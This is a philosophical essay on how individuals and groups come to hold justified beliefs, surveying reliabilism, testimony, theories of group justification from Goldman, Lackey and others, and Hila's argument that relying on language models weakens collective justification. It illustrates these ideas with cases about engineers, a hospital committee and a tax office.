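# Language models and justified belief in human groups

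## Justified belief, reliance on others, and limited minds

Social epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge from and with one another. Most of what anyone believes about medicine, history or the safety of a bridge comes from other people's work, and philosophers have long asked what makes these second-hand beliefs reasonable. The question now also applies to beliefs people get from large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask these programs things they would once have asked a colleague or looked up in a reference book, and then repeat the answers to others.

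Suppose a structural engineer asks a language model how much load a certain anchor bolt will bear in cracked concrete. The model's figure looks plausible and she is busy, so she puts it in her drawings. A colleague copies it into a second project, and a building inspector who trusts both engineers approves the work. The figure happens to be correct. The inspector relies on the engineers, and the engineers rely on the model. Years earlier, technicians tested bolts in a laboratory and a committee turned the results into a published table, but the engineer has never seen the table and doesn't know whether the model's figure comes from it. Philosophers disagree about who has good grounds for belief in cases like this, and most of their disagreement predates chatbots.

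### What justification adds to true belief

A juror who settles on a verdict by tossing a coin may get it right, but she does not know that the defendant is guilty. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asked what one must add to a true belief to get knowledge. Long, in *Epistemic Justification*, calls this the most important question in the history of epistemology. Philosophers usually call what must be added justification, or warrant. On the textbook analysis, a person knows something if she believes it, it is true, and she has good reasons for believing it. In 1963, Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in which someone meets all three conditions by luck, and philosophers have argued ever since about what more knowledge requires.

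They also argue about where justification comes from. Internalists say it depends only on what lies within the believer's own perspective, typically reasons she could find by reflection. For them, a detective has justification if she can point to the fingerprints and the broken alibi. Externalists say that facts outside that perspective can matter too. If two cooks read the same temperature off thermometers that look alike, but one thermometer has a fault that neither cook could suspect, an externalist can say that only the cook with the working thermometer has a justified belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* frames the dispute as whether two thinkers who are exactly alike on the inside have justification for exactly the same beliefs, as internalists hold.

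The same entry contains a good example for each camp. Laurence BonJour (1980) describes Norman, a clairvoyant whose power is completely reliable but who has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. BonJour thought it obvious that this belief lacks justification. Amia Srinivasan (2020) describes Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent who leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist. He is, and she picked up on subtle cues without noticing them, so she cannot say what gave him away. Srinivasan thinks Nour nevertheless knows that he is racist. The engineer is in a similar position because she cannot say why the figure is right, but unlike Norman, she probably has some experience of how the model's earlier answers turned out.

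The main externalist theory is reliabilism. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, observed that processes that plainly fail to justify beliefs, such as wishful thinking and guesswork, often lead to error, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. He proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that produced it. Someone who had a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards therefore has a better justified belief than someone who glimpsed it from far away. The believer does not have to know that the process is reliable or be able to defend the belief. A person who has forgotten her evidence can still be justified if the evidence was good and her memory has preserved the conclusion. The process also does not have to be perfect, so a justified belief can be false.

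Goldman qualified the theory in ways that matter for the engineer. Reasoning and memory work on beliefs a person already has, so he required only that they produce true beliefs when they start from true ones. He added that the starting beliefs must themselves be justified, so correct arithmetic on an unjustified load figure does not give the engineer a justified result. He conceded in a note that a series of fairly reliable steps can be very unreliable as a whole. (If each of ten steps independently goes wrong one time in twenty, the chance that all ten go right is about 60 percent.) Reliability is also not enough when a person has reason to doubt the belief. In Goldman's example, Jones's trustworthy parents tell him, falsely, that his memories of being seven are not real. The memories are accurate, but Jones should stop relying on them because a proper use of his evidence would lead him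 to do so. An engineer who had read that her model often misquotes load tables would be in Jones's position even if the figure it gave her was right.

Deciding which process to measure is harder. Goldman admitted that he could not say exactly how broadly to define a process, and the definition matters here because trusting language models in general and trusting this model for a number it has not looked up may differ greatly in reliability. He also limited the process, with some hesitation, to what happens inside the believer. On his version, we evaluate the engineer's habit of accepting such answers, and the system that produced them matters only through its effect on how often that habit gives her true beliefs.

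Ernest Sosa drew on both camps. In *A Virtue Epistemology*, Sosa (2007) argued for two levels of knowledge, the animal and the reflective. Both rest on apt belief, which Kvanvig, in *Sosa's virtue epistemology*, explains as belief that is true because competent. A child who reads the time correctly off a station clock has animal knowledge. The stationmaster, who reads the same clock and also knows that it gets a signal from an atomic clock every night, has reflective knowledge, because she has a competent view of why her source is reliable. Hilary Kornblith objects that reflection would improve knowledge only if it made beliefs more reliable, and that it does not. Carter and McKenna think Sosa can reply, though they call their defence qualified. This dispute bears on language models because Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, bases his warning about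 them on the special value of reflective knowledge.

### Learning by being told

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for any case of learning something by being told it. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, notes that most of them accept it as an important source of knowledge, and quotes David Hume, who thought no kind of reasoning "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life". They disagree about how much a hearer needs in order to be justified in believing a speaker. Reductionists, in a tradition that goes back to Hume, hold that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not rest on other testimony. Non-reductionists, who draw on Thomas Reid, hold that the hearer may believe what she is told unless she has reason to doubt it.

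The worry about Reid's side is that it permits gullibility. In one case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, visiting aliens drop a notebook in which they appear to have written in English that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. A reader has no particular reason to doubt or believe this, and believing it seems irrational. Someone reading a chatbot's answer for the first time is in a similar situation.

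Reductionists face cases in which trust seems reasonable without much support. Three-year-olds learn from their parents long before they can check whether their parents are reliable. A traveller who asks a passer-by the way to her hotel seems entitled to believe the reply. Anyone who tries to establish that people generally tell the truth will soon need other people's confirmation, which makes the argument circular. Some philosophers therefore take a middle position. In one version, the hearer needs only enough reason to keep her trust from being irrational, provided that the speaker is reliable.

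Reid argued that humans are naturally disposed to tell the truth, to believe what others tell them, and to sense when a speaker is not to be trusted. Because this claim is about humans, it does not carry over to software without further argument. Someone could agree with Reid about the passer-by and still want to see the model's track record before trusting it.

### When no one holds all the evidence

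People often pass on what they have only heard from others. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, described a case in which B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. For example, B might be a patient, A an oncologist, and p the claim that a certain drug does not work. Hardwig argued that B then has a good reason to believe p but no evidence for it, because B's learning that A has evidence does not strengthen the case for p. If another expert, C, has evidence against p, A's findings count against C's, but B's confidence in A adds no weight. Most important, a chain of appeals to other people's reasons is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

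Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layman who always did so would hold cruder and less tested beliefs than if he deferred to experts. He can look for signs of bias in an expert and ask other experts about him, but asking them only lengthens the chain of people he relies on. Hardwig granted that even a careful layman will sometimes believe a false claim to expertise.

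Scientists also have to rely on each other. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper, three and a half pages long, with 99 authors. One of them, William Bugg, told him how the group had done the work. About 50 person-years went into building equipment and improving the accelerator, and perhaps another 50 into collecting data. Five regional groups then went through millions of photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events to find the 47 that mattered. Many of the paper's authors did not know how a given number in it was obtained, and since all of them were experimentalists, none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require.

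Hardwig offered two answers to the question of who knows the result and left the choice to his readers. Perhaps a person can know something without having the evidence for it, and even without fully understanding it. Or perhaps the community knows it, and a member can only say "we know". The second answer would keep the old idea that a knower must have the evidence, but it would deny that the knower is always a person. It leads to theories of where a group's justification resides.

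Hardwig demands that the chain end in evidence. In the bolt's case, it does if the model's figure derives from the committee's table, which connects the drawings, however indirectly, to the laboratory. That connection is missing if the model produced a plausible number that happens to match the table, and nobody could tell that from the drawings.

### Limits of the individual mind

Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, built a theory of choice around the limits on what people can do. The economics he was taught assumed that a decision maker knows the options, can calculate what follows from each, and takes the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wrote that there was no evidence that anyone performs such calculations in choices of any complexity. The calculation can be too large even when no information is missing. A chess player sees the whole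 board, but eight moves by each side from the middle of a game can go about 10<sup>24</sup> ways. Simon estimated from two such positions that a player who wants a good move, not necessarily the best, can find one by examining fewer than 100. Time can also be too short to compare every option. Someone selling a house may have to accept or refuse each offer before the next one comes, so he sets a price he would be content with and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon called this satisficing, and he called the general approach bounded rationality. The standard for "good enough" rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon listed dividing a decision among specialists as another way of coping with the same limits. His theory therefore covers both Hardwig's 99 physicists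 and the engineer who stops at the first plausible figure.

Dual-process theories in psychology concern the kind of thinking a person does before she stops. They divide thinking into fast, automatic processes, known as System 1, and slow, effortful ones, known as System 2. Reading a street sign in one's own language uses System 1, while multiplying 17 by 24 in one's head uses System 2 for most people. Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced the labels in 2000, and Daniel Kahneman later made them famous. The labels refer to types of process, not to two parts of the brain. Fast processes can be accurate, as when an experienced doctor recognises a rash at a glance. A satisficer can use either system. The engineer might have accepted her figure because it looked right, or because it agreed with her rough estimate of what such a bolt should hold.

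### Answers from a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training compares the network's output with the output it should have given, and a procedure called backpropagation, which Hila describes in some detail, works out how to change each weight to shrink the error. A language model first trains by predicting the next piece of a text, and later rounds of training reward answers that people prefer or that automatic tests confirm. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text so far and repeats. No step in this process separately checks whether the sentence is true. But the models of 2026 can also search the web, write and run code, and submit a mathematical proof to a proof checker, a program that verifies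 each logical step. The engineer's figure could therefore have come from the weights alone, from a manufacturer's table the model had just opened, or from a calculation, and the answer might read much the same in each case.

Philosophers and other researchers hold three main views about how such answers affect justified belief in a group. Hila holds that routine reliance on them weakens it, because people who can get correct answers without understanding them stop doing the work that everyone's justification depends on. Others regard language models as one more reliable source, which people may trust as far as its record allows, just as they trust instruments and encyclopedias. A third group holds that a model's answer carries no justification of its own, and that any justification the engineer has for believing her figure comes from the people who tested the bolts and from anyone who checks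 the figure.

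## Where justified belief resides in a group

Hardwig suggested that a physicist with 98 co-authors may be entitled to say only "we know". This raises the question of what it takes for a group to know something, or to believe it with good reason. People often talk as if groups have knowledge and beliefs. Newspapers report what the central bank believes about inflation, and courts decide whether a drug company knew about a side effect. Philosophers disagree about how literally to take such talk, and about how much of a group's justification its members must have themselves.

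### Counting the members

Anthony Quinton (1975) held that talk of a group's mental states is "always an indirect way of ascribing such predicates to its members" (quoted in Gilbert and Pilchman, *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*). On his view, to say that the working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most workers are. Philosophers call views like this summative. A summativist about justification holds that a group's belief is justified if enough of its members' beliefs are. If nine in ten geologists have good grounds for thinking that a fault is active, it is hard to see what more geologists as a group could need for their belief to be justified. This view also doesn't require a group to have a mind of its own.

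Gilbert and Pilchman's counterexample is a conversation about the weather. Joe says "Lovely day!" to be pleasant, and Karen agrees in order to be agreeable. When they then meet Fred, who grumbles about the weather, Karen tells him "We think it's a lovely day!" She seems to be right about what they think as a pair, whatever each privately thinks.

A harder problem arises in courts. Legal scholars call it the doctrinal paradox, and philosophers call it the discursive dilemma. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. He is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

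| | Valid contract? | Did he break it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views are inconsistent, even though each judge is consistent. If the court votes only on liability, the defendant wins. If it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion that follows, he loses. The reverse can also happen. In a case from Philip Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), an appellant gets a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced him to confess. A majority rejects each ground, but a majority also favours the retrial.

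Counting the votes differently does not solve the dilemma, which List and Pettit (2002) proved is an instance of a general impossibility. No procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it must work whenever each member's views are consistent, give every member equal weight, and settle every proposition by the same rule, using only the members' judgments on that proposition.

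The table shows why for three judges. Under these conditions, only the number of votes for a claim can matter. The court must accept exactly one of "there was a contract" (two votes) and "there was no contract" (one vote), so two votes and one vote must lead to opposite results. If two votes are enough, the court accepts that there was a contract, that there was a breach and that he is not liable, and these claims contradict each other. If the court instead accepts claims with one vote and rejects claims with two, it finds him liable while denying that there was a contract.

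List and Pettit infer from this, in *Group agency and supervenience*, that a rational group's judgment on a proposition cannot in general be a function of its members' judgments on that same proposition. A court that votes on the premises can hold the defendant liable although two of its three judges think he is not. List and Pettit conclude that groups can be agents with judgments of their own. These judgments can still be explained, since anyone who knows the voting procedure and each judge's view on each question can work out the verdict. But a summativist would have to say that the court's view on liability lacks justification, because at most one judge justifiably holds it. That is awkward when a majority supports each premise and the conclusion follows from the premises.

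A summativist could reply that the court does not believe its verdict. L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief, a disposition to feel that something is true, from acceptance, a policy of using it as a premise. He thought that organisations accept things but do not believe them. Gilbert and Pilchman answer that Cohen based his definition of belief on individuals. They think group belief needs its own study before anyone decides that groups cannot have it.

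### What the members agree to count as a reason

Margaret Gilbert's account of collective belief starts from what people do when they form a view together. She called it the joint acceptance model in *Modelling collective belief* (Gilbert, 1987). In a later formulation, the members of a group collectively believe something if they are jointly committed to believing it as a body. Someone who decides to go to the shop can drop the plan by changing her mind, but a party to a joint commitment cannot cancel it alone, and the others may rebuke her if she contradicts the shared view.

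Frederick Schmitt (1994) extended this idea from belief to justification. According to Schwengerer's *An Anchored Joint Acceptance Account of Group Justification*, Schmitt holds that a group's belief is justified if the group has a good reason for it and holds it for that reason. On this view, a group has a reason if all its members would openly express willingness to accept it jointly as the group's reason. Raul Hakli (2011) asks instead whether the group can defend the belief against reasonable challenges, using reasons it collectively accepts and the standards of the community it belongs to.

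Juries make the best case for joint acceptance. *When Do Groups Know*, an article in The Philosophers' Magazine that sets out the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's view, describes a murder trial in which every juror has heard reliable hearsay that the defendant fled the scene with blood on his clothes. The judge has ruled the hearsay inadmissible, so the jury must ignore it. Each juror has good reason to think the defendant guilty, but the jury seems justified in believing him innocent on the remaining evidence. Joint acceptance explains this because the jurors have accepted only the admissible evidence as the jury's reasons. Hakli gives the example of a team of forecasters that issues a single forecast although no member believes it.

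Lackey objects that people can accept things at will. She imagines that everyone who matters at the tobacco company Philip Morris knows the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer and privately thinks it gives the company a reason to print warnings. None of them will accept it as the company's reason, because of the financial and legal consequences. If joint acceptance determines what reasons a group has, the company has no reason to print warnings. In a worse version, the members jointly accept that all the scientists involved are liars, which on the same view gives the company a reason to dismiss their results.

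Schwengerer tries to save the account by limiting how much justification a group can have. Jointly accepted reasons give the group some initial justification, but it can have no more than it would have if it also held the evidence it ought to hold. He compares the company to a physicist, imagined by Hilary Kornblith, who stops listening whenever a colleague is about to mention evidence against his pet theory. The evidence the physicist has supports the theory, but his belief in it is not justified. For Schwengerer, what a group ought to have considered depends partly on what its members believe. He admits that this brings him close to Lackey's account, perhaps too close for people who were attracted to joint acceptance.

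### From members' beliefs to the group's belief

In a 2014 paper, Goldman extended his reliabilism to groups, calling the view social process reliabilism. He treated a group's belief as the output of a process, such as a majority vote, that takes the members' beliefs as inputs. The group's belief is justified only to the degree that the process is reliable when its inputs are true, the same condition he had already set for reasoning and memory. Group justification comes in degrees, although he treated each member's belief as simply justified or not. Other things being equal, a group's belief is better justified the larger the share of members who justifiably hold it and the smaller the share who justifiably reject it.

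This lets Goldman separate what a group believes from how well justified the belief is. Suppose nine of twelve school trustees believe that the roof is unsafe, four because they have read the surveyor's report and five because of a rumour. The board then believes this by majority vote. Only the four who read the report contribute to justifying the belief, so it is less well justified than the nine-to-three vote suggests.

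Goldman had to explain how justification can pass from one mind to another. He drew on Sanford Goldberg's argument that a reliable process can extend beyond one person. Memory carries a belief from a person's past to her present, and testimony can carry one from a speaker to a hearer in much the same way. Goldman accepted that a process can extend across people, but thought that combining members' beliefs is more like a group reasoning with itself than like members telling the group things. His theory also takes beliefs as inputs, whereas real committees count votes, and people sometimes vote for what suits them rather than what they believe.

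### The museum guards

Goldman illustrated his theory with guards at the British Museum, and Lackey used a version of the example to argue against the theory. In her version, each of 100 guards justifiably believes that one of the guards is planning to steal a famous painting. Guards 1 to 20 believe this because they have good grounds for thinking that only Albert is planning a theft. Guards 21 to 40 have good grounds for thinking that only Bernard is, and the other guards suspect other colleagues. The guards therefore share a belief, but their reasons for it cannot all be right.

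The version in the Philosophers' Magazine has 99 prison guards and three inmates, Alan, Bart and Chris, the only people who could be planning an escape. Thirty-three guards justifiably believe that only Alan is planning one, 33 that only Bart is, and 33 that only Chris is. All 99 therefore justifiably believe that someone is planning an escape, but 66 also justifiably believe that Alan is not, 66 that Bart is not, and 66 that Chris is not. If a group justifiably believes whatever a majority of its members justifiably believe, the guards as a group justifiably believe both that someone is planning an escape and that no one is. Lackey calls this the Group Justification Paradox.

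The guards' case is a problem for the simple summative view and Goldman's account, because on both the belief in a plot is as justified as a group belief can be. The judges' table showed that majority beliefs on connected questions can conflict, and in the guards' case each of the conflicting beliefs is also justified. The case is easier for a joint acceptance theorist to handle, because the guards have not agreed on any reason for thinking that there is a plot.

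Lackey developed her own account in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021) in response to both the guards and the tobacco company. A significant percentage of the operative members, those with a say in what the group decides, must justifiably believe the claim, and their grounds must be coherent when combined. The guards fail this condition. The claim must also be one that would still have enough support if the members disclosed everything relevant and discussed it rationally, as their duties require. Lackey motivates this disclosure test with another museum, where each of 100 guards has good grounds for believing that a man stole a painting. The grounds fit together, but for each set of grounds, some guard has information that undermines it. For example, one guard may have seen the print of a large boot, while another knows that a female electrician wore those boots that night.

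The reference to duties is meant to cover evidence that members should have collected. Silva (2017), in *Justified Group Belief Is Evidentially Responsible Group Belief*, adapts one of Lackey's cases. Three detectives spend ten minutes looking into a missing painting, find strong evidence of theft, and stop, although they know they could easily find out more. Five more minutes would have shown that the curator had moved the painting for an exhibition. Silva agrees that the team's belief in the theft is not justified, but he thinks Lackey asks too much of the members, since a group can handle their evidence properly even when none of them does. On his account, a group's belief is justified only if the group has enough evidence for it, that evidence is not undermined by the rest of what enough of its operative members know, and the group is epistemically responsible in relying on it.

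Jessica Brown, whose book *Groups as Epistemic and Moral Agents* appeared in 2024, doubts that a group's justification depends on everything its members know between them. For example, if she has secretly signed a contract to move to another university, that is part of her evidence but surely not her department's. For groups that form a view by combining members' opinions, she suggests a model based on testimony. If the group is an agent distinct from its members, they can testify to it as a witness testifies to a court. The group's belief is then justified if the members are reliable sources, the group takes up their testimony reliably, and it has no reason to doubt them.

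Brown supports this with one of Lackey's own examples, in which a creationist teacher teaches evolution accurately without believing it. The pupils end up better placed than their teacher. By the same reasoning, a group may be better placed than its members, even when their combined evidence does not support what it believes. If 100 sensible guards told a museum director that a theft was coming, without naming anyone, the director might reasonably believe them, so Lackey's verdict on the guards is less obvious than it first appears.

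### Knowledge that no member has

All these accounts tie the group's position to something its current members believe, accept or report. Alexander Bird (2010) dropped that requirement for science. He writes about knowledge, but one of his conditions plays the role that justification plays in other accounts. According to Povich's *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, Bird holds that a community knows a truth if the relevant members can access it and the community is organised so that it produces statements, has mechanisms whose function is to make those statements likely to be true, and uses them in its actions or further inquiries. In science, these mechanisms include peer review and replication.

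Bird compares two scientists. Dr Q makes a discovery, tells no one and dies, leaving the result in a drawer. Dr N publishes hers in a reputable journal, then she dies and every reader forgets it. Nobody alive knows either result, but Bird thinks the scientific community knows Dr N's, because anyone who needs it can look it up. In *When is There a Group that Knows*, Bird later drew on Durkheim's sociology and on research into distributed cognition, which studies how people and their tools share the work of thinking. Ross, reviewing Bird's book *Knowing Science*, finds it persuasive that science, rather than individual scientists, accumulates knowledge.

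Lackey objects that anyone who knows something can rationally act on it. If regulators who had never heard of Dr N's result approved a drug whose safety depended on it, they would just be lucky. Povich replies that they would be acting *in accordance with* the result without acting *on* it. To act on it, the community would have to use the publication in making its decision. In his example, the community does this although nobody is aware of the result. One reliable automated system checks old papers for statistical soundness and passes Dr N's finding to another, which recommends a drug, and an official clicks "approve". Povich thinks it plausible that the community has then acted on what it knows.

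Lackey also asks what happens if nearly all scientists come to believe the opposite of Dr N's result. Povich replies that the published finding could undermine their belief, rather than the other way round, because searching the literature is something like remembering, but for a community. I think this is the weaker of his replies, because we don't usually say that a person knows something they have failed to remember for decades.

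### A committee that asks a language model

A hospital committee of seven has to decide whether doctors can safely prescribe a new antibiotic together with a common blood thinner. The evening before the meeting, each member asks the same language model and gets the answer that the combination is safe (proposition T). Nobody checks the hospital's drug interaction database or calls a pharmacist. The committee votes unanimously for T, which is true, and adds it to the prescribing guidelines.

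A summativist must assess each member's belief separately. If accepting such answers is a reliable habit and the members have no reason for doubt, a reliabilist will call all seven beliefs justified. A reductionist about testimony will also want each member to have positive reasons for trusting the model. Since all seven members did the same thing, their beliefs are probably either all justified or all unjustified. If all are justified, the committee's belief has the strongest support a summativist can ask for, although it comes from seven readings of what is in effect one answer.

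Goldman's account gives nearly the same result. A unanimous vote produces a true group belief whenever the members' beliefs are true, so the procedure passes his test. It also passes along any error that all the members share, so the committee is wrong whenever all seven have accepted the same false answer from the model. Goldman's proportions do not distinguish between seven members who share a source and seven who each consulted a different one.

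For a joint acceptance theorist, whether the committee's belief in T is justified depends on what the committee would give as its reason. On Schmitt's account, "the model told us" is the committee's reason if the members would all openly accept it as such, and the remaining question is whether it is a good one. Hakli would ask how the committee could answer a pharmacist who wants to know which study shows that T is true. If hospital doctors expect a citation, the committee cannot defend T and its belief is not justified. If the doctors came to regard a model's answer as an adequate reply, the same committee could be justified without having done anything differently.

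On Lackey's account, the members' grounds are coherent, since they are all the same. Their failure to check matters only if checking would have turned up evidence against T. Because the database confirms T, the committee's belief is justified as long as the members' own beliefs are. If the database had contained a serious warning, a committee that behaved the same way would have lacked justification, like the detectives who stopped after ten minutes. On Silva's stricter account, if the committee had a duty to check, it acted irresponsibly by relying on the model alone, even though the entry nobody read was favourable.

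Brown's testimonial model allows the committee to be justified even if its members are not, provided that they are reliable sources. On this question they are about as reliable as the language model. The committee is less clearly a reliable listener, because it treats the seven reports as independent without asking where any of the members got the information.

Bird's conditions point to the committee's procedures. It produces guidelines, doctors act on them, and its meetings exist partly to catch mistakes. But if Bird's condition requires a mechanism that works, and not just one meant to catch mistakes, the committee fails it, because nobody at the meeting had any information that could have exposed an error. The wider medical community may still know T if someone has published a sound trial. Povich's distinction then applies to the committee. If the model drew its answer from the trial,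 the vote resembles the official's click on "approve", and the committee may be acting on what the medical community knows. If the model produced a plausible sentence that happened to be true, the committee is acting only in accordance with that knowledge.

The accounts disagree further if one member checks. Suppose a pharmacist on the committee looks T up, finds it confirmed, and votes yes without mentioning it. Suppose also that relying on the model alone does not justify the other six. A summativist then finds one justified belief in seven, which Lackey would probably not count as a significant percentage. A joint acceptance theorist finds no change, because the others have not accepted the database entry as the committee's reason. On Bird's view, the pharmacist's check could decide whether the committee's belief is justified. The pharmacist would have objected if the database had contained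 a warning, so the committee now has a working safeguard, even though six of its members do not know about it. Hardwig's physicists relied on one another in much the same way, and Hila's argument about collective justification concerns what happens when fewer people check.

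## The argument that reliance on language models weakens collective justification

Angjelin Hila starts from Simon's point that people have limited information, time and computing power. No one can work through the grounds for more than a small part of what they believe, so Hila concludes that a society knows as much as it does only because its members divide the work. For example, a commuter crosses a bridge without checking the engineer's calculations, and the engineer uses equations she has never derived. Hila thinks this arrangement is sound as long as somebody in it understands why the equations hold, but he fears that language models will leave fewer and fewer people who do.

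His argument comes down to six steps:

1. People with limited minds must take most of their beliefs from others.
2. Doing so is reasonable because, for each claim, someone in the chain understands the grounds.
3. Language models pass on well-founded claims reliably, but they do not understand why the claims are true.
4. Because the models are reliable, people can get correct answers without understanding them, and so have less reason to make the effort.
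5. Fewer people therefore understand the grounds for what the group believes.
6. The group's beliefs therefore become less justified, whether or not they remain true.

The second step resembles Hardwig's demand that a chain of appeals to authority end with someone who has the evidence. Hila's example is the existence of transfinite numbers, the infinite numbers of set theory. A student may accept their existence because mathematicians have a proof, but Hila holds that only the proof justifies the claim, so somebody has to be able to follow it.

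The third step assumes that models can transmit justification but not create it, which is itself disputed. Hila presented the argument in 2025, and some of its claims about what models can do are already out of date. He wrote that neural networks cannot evaluate evidence, and he counted BERT, a Google language model from 2018, as state of the art. Current models can look things up and run calculations before they answer. But the fourth and fifth steps concern what people do when they can easily get reliable answers, and better models make those steps more plausible.

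### What a group needs

Hila is an internalist about the highest grade of knowledge. He holds that a belief is knowledge only if reasons support it, and that reflective knowledge includes access to those reasons. He also gives reliabilism a large role, because perception and memory must track the truth before anyone can reflect, and students get most of their abstract knowledge from textbooks and teachers they simply trust. But he thinks reliability alone cannot explain why human knowledge grows. People improve a theory by examining the reasons for it and finding a fault, which they could not do if they had received only its conclusions.

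Hila rejects the assumption that a theory of knowledge must be either internalist or externalist, and sets three conditions for collective justification. The internalist condition requires people with reflective knowledge to establish what is true within each field. The externalist condition requires reliable channels that carry results from one field to another. Because both can fail, the normative condition requires people to develop habits that make them more likely to find the truth and pass it on. He considers each condition necessary and the three together sufficient.

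In a vaccination programme, for example, immunologists understand why the vaccine works, and journals, regulators and training courses bring their results to nurses who could not have obtained them. If a batch seems faulty, a nurse reports it and the regulator checks it again. The nurses would have nothing sound to pass on without the immunologists' work, and a mistake could spread through the whole system if nobody reported faults.

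Under the normative standard, each person has two duties. In her field of professional responsibility, she must reason from the evidence to the highest standard available to her. For everything else, she must keep judging whether her sources deserve trust. The nurse does not need to learn immunology, but she should notice if the regulator starts approving vaccines without trials. Hila thinks that institutions and individuals hold each other to good standards in this way.

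### How one person's shortcut becomes a group's loss

Hila lists four threats, which a single workplace can illustrate. Suppose the staff of a tax advice office begin asking a language model which expenses their clients can deduct. Soon they stop looking up the statute before they advise anyone. This weakens the office's epistemic norms, the practices by which people check what they believe. A trainee who passes her assessments with the model's help has less incentive to learn tax law. After some years the office as a whole knows less law and is worse at improving its own guidance, which Hila calls the diffusion of ignorance. Finally, someone copies a wrong answer into a standard letter, and nobody who sends the letter knows enough to notice. Hila calls this the transmission of error.

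He describes a local-to-global effect, in which enough individuals lower their standards to reduce the "net justifiedness" of what the group knows, and a global-to-local effect, in which the group's new habits lower the standards of its members. One adviser who skips the statute makes little difference to the office, but once most of them skip it, the manager plans on ten minutes per letter, and an adviser who still reads the law falls behind.

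Hila expects the models to get worse as well. They learn from what people have written, so if fewer people reason things through, later models will have less reliable training material. This worry is weaker where developers can train a model against automatic tests, as they can for computer code, and stronger where only a knowledgeable reader can check the output.

What Hila calls the AI-performance-reasoning trade-off underlies all four threats. As a model performs better, its users have less incentive to reason through their tasks. He bases this on the linguist George Zipf's principle of least effort, which says that people take the easiest route to the information they need. He expects the strength of the effect to vary with the task and the person. A better model can therefore leave a group with more mistakes. Suppose a model gets one answer in ten wrong, and its wary users check everything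 and catch nine errors in ten, so ten wrong answers per thousand get through. A better model gets only one answer in fifty wrong, but its users now check only one answer in ten, so about eighteen wrong answers per thousand get through. If a model is almost never wrong, transmission of error is no longer much of a problem, but the incentive to learn is at its weakest. Hila infers all this from how incentives work and does not measure it.

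### Ten engineers and a footbridge

Suppose ten engineers design a footbridge from ten assumptions, such as how large a crowd it must carry, how strong the wind can get, and how deeply the river can erode its bed. Each engineer understands the grounds for one assumption and trusts her colleagues on the other nine. The firm then starts using a language model whose answers are exactly as reliable as the colleagues' were. A few years later, only three of the assumptions still have an engineer who understands the grounds for them, and anyone with a question about the other seven asks the model.

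A reliabilist can say that nothing important has changed. If each of the ten assumptions independently has a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 90 percent, before and after the model is introduced. Hila would say that net justifiedness has fallen, but he does not define the term, and it could mean at least two things.

Net justifiedness could refer to the proportion of people's beliefs for which they have their own reasons. The ten engineers hold ten beliefs each, or 100 in total. At the start, each engineer understands the grounds for one of her beliefs, so ten of the 100 meet the standard. Afterwards, three do. This is a drop of seven percentage points in a firm where 90 of the 100 beliefs already rested on trust. Net justifiedness could instead refer to coverage, the proportion of claims that at least one member understands. Coverage falls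 from all ten assumptions to three.

| | Before the model | After the model | If all ten engineers study the same three assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten assumptions are right | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Beliefs backed by the holder's own reasons | 10 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Assumptions that someone understands | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The last column shows what happens if the engineers use the model as a tutor but all study the same topics. The average engineer then understands three times as much as at the start, but there are still seven assumptions that nobody understands. Hila's argument is better read as being about coverage, because his second step requires only that someone in the chain understand the grounds. This reading also changes what would count as evidence for his conclusion. Millions of people could stop learning how vaccines work without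 reducing coverage, as long as immunologists still learned it, but coverage could fall with no change in the average if a single specialist retired without a successor.

Even if the answers are as reliable as ever, it matters whether anyone understands them when circumstances change. Suppose the city decides to let delivery vans use the footbridge, and this makes one of the ten assumptions false. Before the firm used the model, some engineer understood that assumption and could have worked out how the vans would affect it. Now, if the false assumption is equally likely to be any of the ten, the chance that an engineer understands it is three in ten. Hila makes a similar point about engineering standards, which engineers can revise in light of new evidence because they can examine the reasons for them. The model might also detect the problem with the vans, in which case the loss of coverage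 would do the firm less harm.

The grounds for the other seven assumptions may also survive in an old design report. On Bird's view, a scientific community still knows what Dr N published even though everyone has forgotten it, and he could say the same about the firm. Hila does not make clear whether past understanding is enough. He writes that engineers can rely on the Pythagorean theorem because somebody discovered a proof generations ago, which suggests that it is. But in that case, reliance on models cannot make old knowledge less justified and can only slow the growth of new knowledge. To reach his sixth step, he needs people alive now who can read and follow the design report.

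### Most people already know little

A strict reading of Hila's internalism implies that people don't know most of what they seem to know, and that this was true long before chatbots. BonJour, who invented the clairvoyant Norman, held that a belief is justified only if the believer has critically reflected on it. Kornblith, in *Epistemic Justification and Reflection*, points out that people form and keep the vast majority of their beliefs without reflecting, so this standard would leave them with "precious little knowledge". Hardwig noticed that such views have a paradoxical consequence. As a culture's knowledge grows, each person can check a smaller part of it, so its members would become less rational.

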